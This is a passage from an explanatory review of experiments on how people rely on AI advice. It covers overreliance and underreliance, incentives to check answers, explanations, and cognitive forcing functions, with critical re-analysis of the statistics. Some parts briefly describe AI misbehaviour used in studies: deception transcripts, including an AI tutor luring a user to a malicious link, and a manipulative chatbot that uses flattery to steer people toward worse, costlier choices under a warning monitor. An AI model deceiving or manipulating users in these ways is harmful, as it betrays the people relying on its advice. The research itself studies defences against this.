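Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried to extend this to a much wider range of questions, including long reading passages, graduate-level science and transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving its user. On 952 test questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the majority vote of human participants 49.9%. Using confidence to choose between the two answers raised accuracy to 69.3% at best, and the study was far too small to distinguish that 0.4-point gain from zero.

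Combining people's answers with the AI's could gain little, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were. On the deception transcripts, it separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on questions where the AI was least confident. The test set had 122 of these questions, of which the AI answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. Some participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. For others, the AI divided the question into a list of subtasks, the participants worked through them, and the AI combined the results into a final answer. The table shows how often individual answers were right.

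| | No help from the study | AI's top two answers | Delegated subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |

Participants in the comparison group could search the internet and use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, so they were not strictly working alone.

Seeing the top two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right (p = 0.006). Where the AI was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.213). Xu and colleagues take this as evidence of overreliance. Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% when it was wrong.

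This is weaker evidence of overreliance than it sounds. Right answers help more than wrong ones, so we would expect even careful readers to gain on one group of questions and not on the other. If wrong suggestions had led many people to give up right answers, accuracy on the 76 questions should have fallen, but it didn't. The uncertainty ranges for the two gains also overlap (5.8 to 29.0 points and −2.2 to 12.7 points), so the experiment doesn't firmly establish that the gains differ.

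The 61.0% figure is hard to interpret too. People who adopted a suggestion on these questions were still right 22.0% of the time, presumably because some chose the AI's second answer when only its first was wrong. Those who rejected the suggestions were right slightly more often, at 28.9%, but they may have known more.

Delegated subtasks did not produce the same asymmetry, but they did not measurably help on either group of questions. Xu and colleagues link the lack of asymmetry to participants working on subtasks without seeing the AI's answers. But they also describe an interface that shows the AI's proposed answer beside each subtask. If that description is right, hiding the answers can't explain the result.

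A flaw in the method explains much of the result. When the AI divided a deception transcript into subtasks, it broke down the topic of the conversation and left out the question of whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one case, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link, and the subtasks were about weeds and groundcover plants. Delegation produced a wrong answer to every deception question. Judging by the AI's accuracy on each set of questions, 14 of the 46 it answered correctly were deception questions, so delegation could hardly have shown a large gain on those 46, whatever participants did with the advice.

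The two studies differ most in how accurate people were on the questions they received. Giving people the questions the AI is unsure about doesn't help much if they do worse on them than the AI. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, people were about 11 points more accurate than the AI on the sentences it was unsure about. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, individuals scored 28.4% on the low-confidence questions and the AI scored 37.7%.

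### Good advice that people reject

Xu and colleagues also compared the majority answer to each low-confidence question with and without the AI's suggestions. They counted 15 questions on which wrong suggestions had apparently led people away from a right answer, and 20 on which people failed to take a right suggestion. The counts are not quite comparable, because the 15 include only questions that the comparison group had answered correctly, while the 20 could include any question on which people were shown a right suggestion and didn't take it. The groups also consisted of different people, so some of the changes will be due to chance. Still, underreliance was at least a comparable problem in this experiment, which the researchers present mainly as evidence of overreliance. Participants tended to focus on the AI's first suggestion, and on some of the hardest questions the right answer was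 its second.

Experts may be especially reluctant to accept advice. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran trivia tournaments that teamed 23 experienced players with 16 AI agents. In one part of the game, players agreed on an answer, saw answers from two agents with explanations and confidence scores, then decided whether to change their answer. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone. They failed to adopt correct suggestions in 3.9% of opportunities and gave up right answers for wrong suggestions in 1.7%.

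These teams had unusual advantages. The question writers tried to write questions on which the players and the AI agents could make up for each other's weaknesses, and the players discussed their answers together. In 5.5% of cases, the team reached a right answer that neither the players nor the agents had given at first, but further discussion may have contributed as much to this as the AI did.

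Underreliance rose to 64.5% when one agent agreed with the players' wrong answer and the other gave the right one. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the players had little way of knowing that the agent who agreed with them was wrong. Agreement from a second source is normally a reason to be more confident, and the agents' confidence scores were nearly useless for deciding who was right when people and AI disagreed.

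In another part of the game, players could mute an agent to stop it from answering for the team. Gor and colleagues compared these decisions with the best that a team could have done with perfect foresight. Players muted agents too late in 73% of cases, often after they had already lost points to wrong answers. They muted too early in only 18% of cases, but those errors were larger, averaging almost ten questions in a round of 20. Even so, eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving every agent active.

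### What changes as the AI gets better

The earlier formula for joint accuracy, *J* = *p*·*c* + (1−*p*)·*w*, shows why underreliance matters more with a better AI. Here *p* is the AI's accuracy, and *c* and *w* are the team's accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Raising *c* by one point raises joint accuracy by *p* points, and raising *w* by one point raises it by 1−*p* points. A gain in *c* therefore raises joint accuracy four times as much as an equal gain in *w* when the AI is right 80% of the time, and 19 times as much when it is right 95% of the time.

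Suppose a person answering yes-or-no questions rejects 5% of right advice and accepts 70% of wrong advice, as in the invented 82% team, so that *c* = 0.95 and *w* = 0.3. The table shows what happens over 1,000 questions as the AI improves and the person's behaviour stays the same.

| AI accuracy | Errors from accepting wrong advice | Errors from rejecting right advice | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
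| 70% | 210 | 35 | 75.5% |
| 80% | 140 | 40 | 82.0% |
| 90% | 70 | 45 | 88.5% |
| 94% | 42 | 47 | 91.1% |
| 98% | 14 | 49 | 93.7% |

The team beats the AI until the AI's accuracy reaches about 86%. In general, the break-even point is *p* = *w* / (*w* + 1 − *c*). Above it, this person would get more answers right by following every recommendation. Accepting wrong advice still causes most of the team's errors until the AI's accuracy reaches about 93%, after which rejecting right advice causes more. At 98%, eliminating overreliance would add 1.4 points to the team's accuracy, while eliminating underreliance would add 4.9.

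People's behavior will probably change as an AI improves. In the trivia tournaments, teams muted an agent less often when it had recently been accurate. A person who trusts a better AI more will reject less of its correct advice but will probably also catch fewer of its errors.

None of this means that people should stop checking accurate systems, because the formula counts every error as equally bad. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in settings such as radiology and bail decisions, rare errors can be extremely costly. If failing to correct an AI error costs *k* times as much as spoiling a right answer, human review is worthwhile when

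*k*·(1−*p*)·*w* > *p*·(1−*c*)

If the AI is right 98% of the time, *k* would have to be a little over eight for review by the person in the table to reduce the total cost of errors, not counting the time they spend on it. The review would still lower accuracy by more than four points.

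## Why people skip the check: effort, reward and the maze experiments

Checking an AI's answer takes time and effort, and people accept more wrong answers when the check is hard or they gain little from being right. They also skip checks when they are already convinced that the AI is right.

### Two explanations

Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). On the low-effort account, people accept wrong advice because they never switch to slow thinking. The AI's answer is already there, it reads well, and nothing prompts them to stop and think. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026), a position paper, describes the brain as a "cognitive miser" that mistakes fluent output for accurate output, and recommends adding friction to AI interfaces. Shaw and Nave think relying on chatbots goes beyond ordinary mental laziness, because people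 no longer form even an intuitive answer of their own.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue instead that people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from it, though not necessarily consciously. They point out that people rarely send an automatically suggested reply to an important email from their boss. On this account, accepting an answer unchecked can be sensible, even for someone who knows that some answers will be wrong.

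Both accounts assume that people dislike mental effort. They differ on whether uncritical acceptance is a fixed habit that an interface has to interrupt, or a response to effort and rewards that a designer could change.

### When a check is worth the effort

The cost-benefit account fits in one inequality. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *q* the accuracy a person would reach by checking, *S* the difference in value to that person between a right and a wrong answer, and *e* the effort of checking, in the same units as *S*. Checking is worthwhile when

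(*q* − *p*)·*S* > *e*

Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence and a wrong one earns nothing. The AI is right 75% of the time, and someone who checks is right 90% of the time. Checking adds an average of 0.15 × 6 = 0.9 pence per answer. If the effort of checking feels like losing 1.2 pence, the person is better off accepting the AI's answer, even though they will be right less often. Checking would be worthwhile if the effort were halved to 0.6 pence or the reward were doubled to 12 pence. If the AI's accuracy rose to 85%, checking would add only 0.3 pence at the original reward.

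*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of this inequality in which the person solves the problem independently. Even a perfectly rational person who knows their own accuracy and the AI's will accept advice from a less accurate AI if the gap is smaller than *e*/*S*. The usual payment scheme encourages this, because a right answer taken from the AI earns as much as one the person worked out.

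### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the cost-benefit account in five experiments with 731 online participants. Participants had to find which of a maze's four possible exits the starting point led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. Participants practised with feedback and then worked without it. The researchers measured overreliance in the loose sense.

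The first experiment (340 participants) varied maze size from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 squares. Half the participants saw only the AI's suggestion. The other half also saw its proposed path highlighted on the maze. The path went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. Without the path, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. The table shows how much the path reduced overreliance, on the statistical model's scale rather than in percentage points.

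| Maze | Estimated reduction | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (10 × 10) | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium (25 × 25) | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Hard (50 × 50) | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

Only the interval for hard mazes excludes zero. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted a reduction on medium mazes too. They suggest those mazes weren't hard enough. The estimates rise with difficulty, as the account predicts, but the intervals overlap so much that the experiment doesn't establish the trend.

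The second experiment made the explanation harder to use by giving another 170 participants the path as a list of written directions ("left, up, right…") beside the maze. They accepted more wrong suggestions than the 170 who had seen the path highlighted, on both medium and hard mazes. The written directions did no better than having no explanation.

In the third experiment, 31 new participants saw explanations that made errors more obvious. For 16 of them, the path stopped where it hit a wall. For the other 15, it turned blue beyond the wall, and this group accepted no wrong suggestions. The sample was small, with about three wrong suggestions per person. Few real systems could offer this kind of help, because an AI that could tell where its path broke the rules could also have looked for a different path. Still, the result shows that people rarely accept an answer when they can see that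 it is wrong.

The fourth experiment (114 participants) varied the bonus for solving hard mazes. Each person earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the mazes, so correcting every error was worth an average of 0.25 cents per maze with the low bonus and 12.5 cents with the high one. At participants' basic pay of $4 for 20 minutes, those amounts equal less than one second and about 37 seconds of their time. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was high (an estimated reduction of 0.93). The highlighted path reduced overreliance more (2.47), although the two estimates come from separate models and are only roughly comparable.

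The first three experiments paid no bonus for accuracy, so participants earned no extra money by checking. Some checked anyway, and a few mentioned that they enjoyed the mazes. The *S* in the inequality therefore has to include enjoyment, pride and other motives that are hard to measure.

The last experiment (76 participants) measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants repeatedly chose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for fewer credits. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written explanation. This fits the effort-and-reward account, but in the first experiment explanations did not reliably reduce overreliance on medium mazes. People may give up credits for an explanation because it lets them finish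 sooner, whether or not they use it to catch errors.

### Explanations that make checking easier

A highlighted path through a maze is an unusually good explanation because anyone who follows it can see whether it crosses a wall. Most explanations of AI advice don't let people check the advice this way. In the hotel-review experiment described earlier, participants saw which words had influenced the classifier, but those words couldn't prove that a review was fake.

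Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is why many earlier studies found that explanations didn't reduce overreliance. Estimating the calories in a photographed meal, for example, takes about as much effort as checking an AI's list of ingredients and adding up their calories. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with the AI more often whether or not it was right. It also cites Fok and Weld's argument that explanations rarely improve joint performance because they don't help people verify the answer.

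Sources may help more than explanations. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) concludes that sources reduce the effort of checking, whereas an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. But a link to a long document doesn't reduce the effort much, and *VArify* (2026) notes that citations can leave users with a lot to read. Extra information can also discourage checking. One participant in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), an experiment on ways of showing a language model's uncertainty, didn't verify an answer because "I found the AI tool to summarize all key information".

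### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein and colleagues tried to correct the incentive directly. They asked 180 online participants to sort 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories within five minutes. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the image themselves on a second screen. The researchers picked ten images that people classified better than the AI, ten that the AI classified better and ten on which they did about equally well.

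They randomly assigned 60 people to each of three payment schemes with the same maximum payout. The usual scheme paid only for right answers. The flat bonus reserved half of that pay for right answers people reached by choosing to solve the image. The targeted bonus paid extra for solving only when the AI's confidence was below 50%.

| | Usual pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
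| Pay for any right answer | 6 pence | 3 pence | 3 pence |
| Extra for solving it | None | 3 pence | 6 pence if AI confidence is low |
| Accepted AI's answer, all images | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accepted where people do better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Accepted where the AI does better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Accuracy on completed images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

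Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer, but much of the drop was on images where accepting was the better choice. The acceptance rate on images where people do better than the AI is the closest measure of overreliance, and it fell by nine percentage points with the targeted bonus and seven with the flat one. The overall rates exaggerate the change because the researchers' weighting gives the most influence to participants who almost always or almost never accepted. Averaged across the three types of image, the acceptance rate fell from 48% to 33% with the targeted bonus.

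The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Holstein and colleagues report that the targeted bonus raised accuracy by one point and the flat bonus lowered it by one, both with p < 0.001. Each difference is about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would normally be well within chance for groups of 60 people. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by about seven points on the images where people do better, but even that effect is small for groups of this size (*d* = 0.25).

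But participants offered the targeted bonus reported a higher cognitive load than those on the usual pay and completed fewer images. Multiplying average accuracy by average images completed gives about 15.4 right answers per person with the targeted bonus, compared with 16.3 with the usual pay.

The flat bonus encouraged people to game the scheme by choosing to solve an image, entering the AI's answer anyway and collecting the extra 3 pence. The rate at which participants chose to solve but gave the AI's answer was 45.4% with the flat bonus, compared with 17.3% under the usual scheme. Not all of this was gaming, since someone who honestly works out an image will often agree with the AI. But some participants said they chose to solve images when they already agreed with the AI, just to get the money.

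*Incentive-Tuning* (2026) suggests another scheme for experiments that rewards accuracy on the cases where the AI is wrong. Researchers can do this because they already know which advice is wrong, whereas an employer would usually have to find the errors first.

### How well each account fits

The maze results count against any version of the low-effort account in which people ignore how much effort checking takes. Highlighting and written directions contained the same information, but only the highlighting, which was easy to read, reduced overreliance. The written directions didn't increase overreliance, which counts against the idea that an explanation makes people trust the AI merely by being there. The blue path is less useful for distinguishing the accounts, because people can notice a change of colour without deliberate thought.

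Raising the stakes doesn't distinguish the two accounts well either. The cost-benefit account predicts that people will check more when they have more to gain. But Shaw and Nave, who start from the low-effort account, also expected rewards and feedback to prompt more deliberate thinking, and they found that people given these rejected wrong advice more often.

Neither account fits the evidence on time pressure well. Both suggest that people should rely on the AI more when time pressure makes careful thinking harder. But in Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people with a 30-second limit opened the chatbot on 49.9% of questions, compared with 53.9% without a limit, and followed its wrong advice about equally often. Consulting a chatbot also takes time, which may explain why the limit didn't increase its use.

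The inequality depends on what people believe about the AI, and the low-effort account may help explain those beliefs. Someone who would be right 90% of the time after checking, and who thinks the AI is also right 90% of the time, has nothing to gain from a check, however little effort it takes. The paid participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments, for example, were confident in answers that were mostly wrong. If fluent writing produced that confidence, they formed the belief through fast thinking and then sensibly decided that checking wasn't worth the effort. The role of belief also makes the cost-benefit account hard to refute, because a researcher can explain almost any failure to check by assuming that the person trusted the AI. None of these experiments measured that belief separately for each answer.

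People's own descriptions support both accounts. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified a language model's output, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. One participant described checking more when a wrong answer would matter more, which is close to the inequality. Others checked only when an answer seemed strange, which would miss plausible-looking errors.

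### What this means for safeguards

The effect of a safeguard depends on which choice it makes harder. In the earlier example, a check was worth 0.9 pence but took effort valued at 1.2 pence. If an employer requires a written justification whenever someone disagrees with the AI, and writing it takes effort valued at another 0.5 pence, checking becomes even less attractive. A compulsory delay before every answer slows everyone down but makes checking no more or less attractive, unless people use the delay to think.

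Adding 0.5 pence of effort only to accepting the AI's answer would make checking worthwhile, because checking would then take just 0.7 pence more effort than accepting. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that cognitive forcing functions work this way. But the AI in the example is right 75% of the time, so most of the added effort would fall on people who were about to accept a right answer. An explanation that cut the effort of checking from 1.2 pence to 0.6 would also make checking worthwhile, without making good advice harder to accept.

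## Making people think before they accept advice: the meal-planning experiment

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the paper usually cited for the claims that cognitive forcing functions reduce overreliance and that people dislike them. In its experiment, forcing helped participants reject wrong advice but didn't measurably raise their overall accuracy, probably because they also lost some of the benefit of correct advice. The evidence that participants disliked forcing is weaker than most summaries suggest.

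### From diagnosis to AI advice

The idea comes from medicine, where many diagnostic errors happen because a doctor knows enough but reasons badly. Medical schools can teach doctors in advance about biases in reasoning. Hospitals can also interrupt the decision with a checklist, a "diagnostic time-out" or an instruction to rule out an alternative. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which interrupting the decision improved diagnoses more than teaching did.

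Buçinca and colleagues started from the low-effort account. They thought people rarely assess each explanation an AI gives, and instead form a general impression of how competent it is. Better explanations can't help people who don't read them, so the interface has to make people engage with them. They predicted that forcing people to engage would improve decisions when the AI was wrong, and so improve decisions overall. They also predicted that people would handle wrong advice best with the interfaces they liked least.

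### The task

Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something low in carbohydrates that tasted similar. They chose first the ingredient to replace and then its substitute, each from a list of about ten. Someone guessing would get the first choice right about 10% of the time and both right about 1% of the time.

The researchers simulated the AI to control its errors. It identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the photographs. In the rest, it failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested removing the next highest, which was a low-carbohydrate food. It listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested four substitutes, with estimates of how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. Participants could catch an error by comparing the list with the photograph, so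 the explanation made errors easier to check than most explanations do.

The choice of substitute was much harder to judge. The researchers counted a substitute as correct only if it had the best combined score for carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity. They calculated flavour similarity from the molecules that two foods share, so nobody could identify the best substitute from a photograph. Participants who rejected the AI's wrong ingredient also lost its help with the substitute, because the substitutes it suggested were for a different food. The choice of ingredient to remove is therefore the better test of whether people caught the AI's errors.

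The experiment compared six interfaces:

- *No AI*: the participant sees only the photograph and the lists.
- *Explanation*: the AI's suggestion and explanation appear immediately.
- *Uncertainty*: this is the same, but the AI's confidence also appears when it is unsure.
- *On demand*: the suggestion and explanation appear only if the participant clicks a button.
- *Update*: the participant answers alone, then sees the suggestion and explanation and can change the answer.
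- *Wait*: the suggestion and explanation appear after 30 seconds, during which a message says that the AI is processing the image.

The on-demand, update and wait interfaces are the forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to pay more attention to an explanation they had asked for, or one that contradicted an answer they had already given. They also expected that people who had to wait would form their own guess and then check whether the explanation supported it.

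The researchers recruited 260 American adults on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and kept 199 for analysis. Each participant answered 13 questions with each of two randomly chosen interfaces. The first question with each interface was for practice, and the AI was wrong on three of the 12 scored questions that followed.

### Fewer wrong suggestions accepted

The table combines the two explanation designs (explanation and uncertainty) and the three forcing designs. The figures are averages from a statistical model, so they don't always add up to exactly 100%.

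| | No AI | Explanation designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When the AI was wrong** | | | |
| Chose the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Chose another wrong ingredient | n/a | 27% | 26% |
| Got both choices right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| **On all questions** | | | |
| Chose the right ingredient to remove | 42% | 56% | 57% |
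| Got both choices right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Making people think before they accepted the AI's advice reduced overreliance in the loose sense from 64% to 48%. It also more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong. Both differences were statistically significant.

The group without AI answered the same questions, so their results give a rough estimate of overreliance in the strict sense. Alone, people would have answered 49 of every 100 of these questions correctly. When they received wrong advice with an explanation, they lost 41 of those 49 right answers, or 84%. With forcing, they lost 22, or 45%. Forcing roughly halved the loss, but people would still have done much better on these questions without the AI.

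The three forcing designs did not differ measurably from one another, so the experiment doesn't show whether a 30-second wait works better or worse than answering first. Showing the AI's confidence also made no measurable difference compared with the explanation alone.

The rule for excluding participants may have exaggerated the benefit. The researchers dropped 49 people who, in more than 55% of questions, chose to remove an ingredient that wasn't on the plate. Careless people who clicked at random could have failed this test, but those who copied the AI would have passed, because even the ingredients it wrongly suggested were on the plate. Random clicking is more tempting when there is no suggestion on the screen to copy, so the rule may have removed careless people more often if they had used a forcing design. Each participant used two interfaces, which would have weakened this effect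 but not necessarily eliminated it.

### Why overall accuracy didn't rise

Across all 12 questions, people chose the right ingredient 56% of the time with explanations and 57% with forcing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The small difference is surprising at first, because a gain of 19 percentage points on a quarter of the questions should raise the total by almost five points.

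The likely reason is that people did worse with forcing when the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues don't give accuracy for those questions separately, but their other figures imply it. In the earlier formula, *J* = *p*·*c* + (1−*p*)·*w*, the AI's accuracy *p* is 0.75, and the table gives the team's overall accuracy *J* and its accuracy *w* when the AI is wrong. The team's accuracy when the AI is right is then

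*c* = (*J* − 0.25·*w*) / 0.75

When the AI was right, accuracy was (0.56 − 0.02) / 0.75 = 0.72 for the explanation designs and (0.57 − 0.0675) / 0.75 = 0.67 for the forcing designs. Over 100 questions, forcing therefore led to about 4.75 more right answers than explanations where the AI was wrong and about 3.75 fewer where it was right, for a net gain of one.

This arithmetic is approximate because it combines rounded averages from separate statistical models, and each average has a standard error of two to four points. The drop from 72% to 67% could easily be smaller or larger, and it could be due to chance alone.

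The same calculation for people who got both choices right gives about 46% with explanations and 41% with forcing when the AI was right. Overall, forcing was two points lower on that measure, a difference that could also be due to chance. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the interventions with a "positive" influence on reliance. That fits the results on wrong advice, but Buçinca and colleagues report that forcing did not improve overall performance as they had predicted.

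Whether forcing raises accuracy also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people kept behaving as they did in this experiment, forcing would raise accuracy only with an AI that was right less than about 79% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, it would lower accuracy by 2.6 points.

All the teams did much worse than the AI, which would have scored 75% alone. They fell short because they often answered wrongly when the AI was right. Out of every 100 questions, people with explanations corrected the AI on about two and answered wrongly on about 21 that it got right. With forcing, they corrected it on about seven and answered wrongly on about 25 that it got right. Buçinca and colleagues attribute part of the gap to overreliance, but accepting every suggestion would have closed it.

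Forcing made people better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more likely to ignore the AI. With explanations, people chose the AI's ingredient about 72% of the time when it was right and 64% when it was wrong, a gap of eight points. With forcing, the gap was about 19 points.

Hiding the advice at random would have lowered accuracy more than forcing did on the questions that the AI got right. To raise accuracy on the AI's errors from 8% to 27%, a designer would have to hide the advice on about 46% of all questions. People without AI were right on about 40% of the questions that the AI got right, so accuracy on those questions would fall to about 57%. With forcing, it was about 67%. This comparison is especially relevant to the on-demand design, where someone who never clicked the button would have avoided wrong advice without thinking any harder. The figures suggest that forcing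 as a whole did more than keep people from seeing the advice.

### What the forcing cost

After using each interface, participants rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| | No AI | Explanation designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I found this task difficult" | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| "The system was complex" | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
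| "I trust this AI's suggestions for optimal replacement" | n/a | 3.91 | 3.72 |

The study measured mental demand by having people rate difficulty, and their ratings were almost identical for the explanation and forcing designs. Only perceived complexity differed significantly between them. People liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less on average, but those differences could be due to chance.

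Summaries of the meal-planning study often misstate what it tested. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) says the study showed that overreliance falls when people have to consider why the AI might be wrong, but none of the study's three forcing designs asked them to do that. The paper also cites the study, along with other work, for the warning that too much disruption can increase cognitive load.

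The study doesn't show that forcing took no extra effort either. Participants answered only one question about how difficult the task was, a much cruder measure than the NASA-TLX, and they may have been rating the meals rather than the interface. The ratings also leave out time. The wait design added six minutes in total to 12 questions, nine of which came with correct advice. If it worked as well as the average forcing design, it added just over half a right answer per person on the three questions where the AI was wrong, and lost almost as much on the other nine.

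Buçinca and colleagues state in their abstract that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), which adapted forcing to text written by a language model, repeats this claim. But the three forcing designs in the meal-planning experiment did not differ measurably in overreliance or ratings, so its results can't be used to rank them.

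The evidence for the trade-off is mainly correlational. People who did better when the AI's advice was wrong tended to like the system less, trust the AI less and find the task harder. From this, Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people performed best on wrong advice in the conditions they liked and trusted least. Interfaces that make people think may be less pleasant to use. But participants gave their ratings after answering the questions, and anyone who had noticed the AI's mistakes had a good reason to trust it less. They would also have found the task harder, since they had to solve those questions themselves. The correlations are consistent with either explanation.

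### Who gained and who disliked it

Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether forcing mainly helped people who were already doing well. They split participants into two halves by their scores on four questions that measure need for cognition. The high-scoring half chose the right ingredient 67% of the time, compared with 44% for the low-scoring half.

| | High need for cognition: explanations | High: forcing | Low need for cognition: explanations | Low: forcing |
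|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Right ingredient, all questions | 66% | 68% | 45% | 44% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Would use it frequently (1 to 5) | 3.75 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 3.86 |

When the advice was wrong, forcing significantly improved all three results among the half of participants who scored higher on need for cognition, but only the choice of the right ingredient among the other half. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing helps people with a high need for cognition more, and warn that it could widen the gap between the two groups.

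The evidence that the two groups benefited unequally is thin. On the clearest measure, choosing the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, the high scorers gained 21 points and the low scorers gained 17. The researchers tested each half separately, but an effect can be significant in one group and not in the other even when it is the same size in both. A later paper, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, nevertheless cites the result as one reason for taking need for cognition into account when deciding how to help each user.

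With explanations alone, people who scored high on enjoyment of thinking accepted wrong advice more often than low scorers (77% compared with 50%), the opposite of what Shaw and Nave found with their chatbot. Low scorers chose the right ingredient about as rarely as high scorers did, so they were no better at catching errors. They more often chose some other wrong ingredient (38% compared with 16%). The overall figures also imply that when the AI was right, high scorers chose its ingredient about 85% of the time and low scorers only 57%. A low rate of overreliance can therefore mean that people answered carelessly, not just that they checked the advice.

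The high scorers trusted forcing designs less than explanation designs, liked them less and found them more complex. The low scorers' ratings didn't differ measurably between the two kinds of design. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports Buçinca as saying that participants disliked the interventions, but the preference ratings show this clearly only for the high-scoring half. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people with a low need for cognition might benefit from stricter forcing and still accept it. The experiment didn't test that, and people who don't mind a 30-second wait may still object to a step that takes real effort.

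### Beyond meal planning

Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a single task with no serious consequences. They expect the results to generalise because even experts making critical decisions rely on mental shortcuts. But their participants had little to gain from checking the AI's advice. They earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work, and only the best performer in each of three batches received a $3 bonus. On the cost-benefit account, people with more at stake would check more often without being forced, so forcing them would have less effect.

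In the Communications of the ACM article, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva suggests that doctors and lawyers may accept interfaces that slow them down, while consumers usually abandon them. The meal-planning experiment provides no evidence on this, because its participants were paid to finish and couldn't switch to a faster tool.

Another limitation is that the simulated AI made only one kind of error, which people could spot by looking carefully at the photograph. Forcing people to think helps only if thinking can expose the error, and many mistakes by real systems are harder to spot.

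Later results with other tasks have been less encouraging. In an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues, cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), cognitive forcing failed to reduce a biased AI's influence on decisions about mental health emergencies. *AI Watchdog* also reports a preregistered experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a manipulative chatbot. The chatbot used flattery and other tricks to steer them towards particular choices, such as a more expensive hotel with worse ratings.

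Without any safeguard, people followed the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time. The rate fell to 53.7% when a separate monitor displayed a warning that they could dismiss. When they also had to write a response to the warning, the rate was 63.0%, which was not measurably different from the rate with no safeguard. The written response was meant to strengthen the warning, but there was no sign that it did. Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment also doesn't establish that the written response weakened the warning. Participants had to respond to a warning about the chatbot rather than think about the problem before seeing its advice, so this isn't a close replication of the meal-planning study.

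### Forcing only some decisions

Buçinca and colleagues expected people to resist a system that made every decision harder. They proposed using the most effective forcing functions only in the small fraction of cases where a predictive model indicated that they would substantially improve the final decision. The prediction would take into account the AI's uncertainty about the case and how much the user enjoyed effortful thinking.

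The results give a rough idea of when forcing would be worthwhile. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient. For questions on which the AI was right, it uses the approximate figures above.

| | When the AI is right | When the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with an explanation | 72% | 8% |
| Advice with forcing | 67% | 27% |
| No advice | 40% | 49% |

Let *r* be the chance that a particular suggestion is wrong. Forcing people to think does better than showing the advice with an explanation when 19·*r* > 5·(1−*r*), or when *r* is above about 21%. Above about 55%, people do better with no advice at all. On these figures, a designer should force people to think when *r* is between about 21% and 55%, show the advice with an explanation when *r* is lower, and hide the advice when *r* is higher.

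The lower threshold is very uncertain because it depends on the five-point drop in accuracy when the AI was right. Forcing would be worthwhile above about 10% if the true drop were two points, and above about 34% if it were ten. The calculation also ignores the user's time and assumes that people respond to forcing the same way on easy and hard questions.

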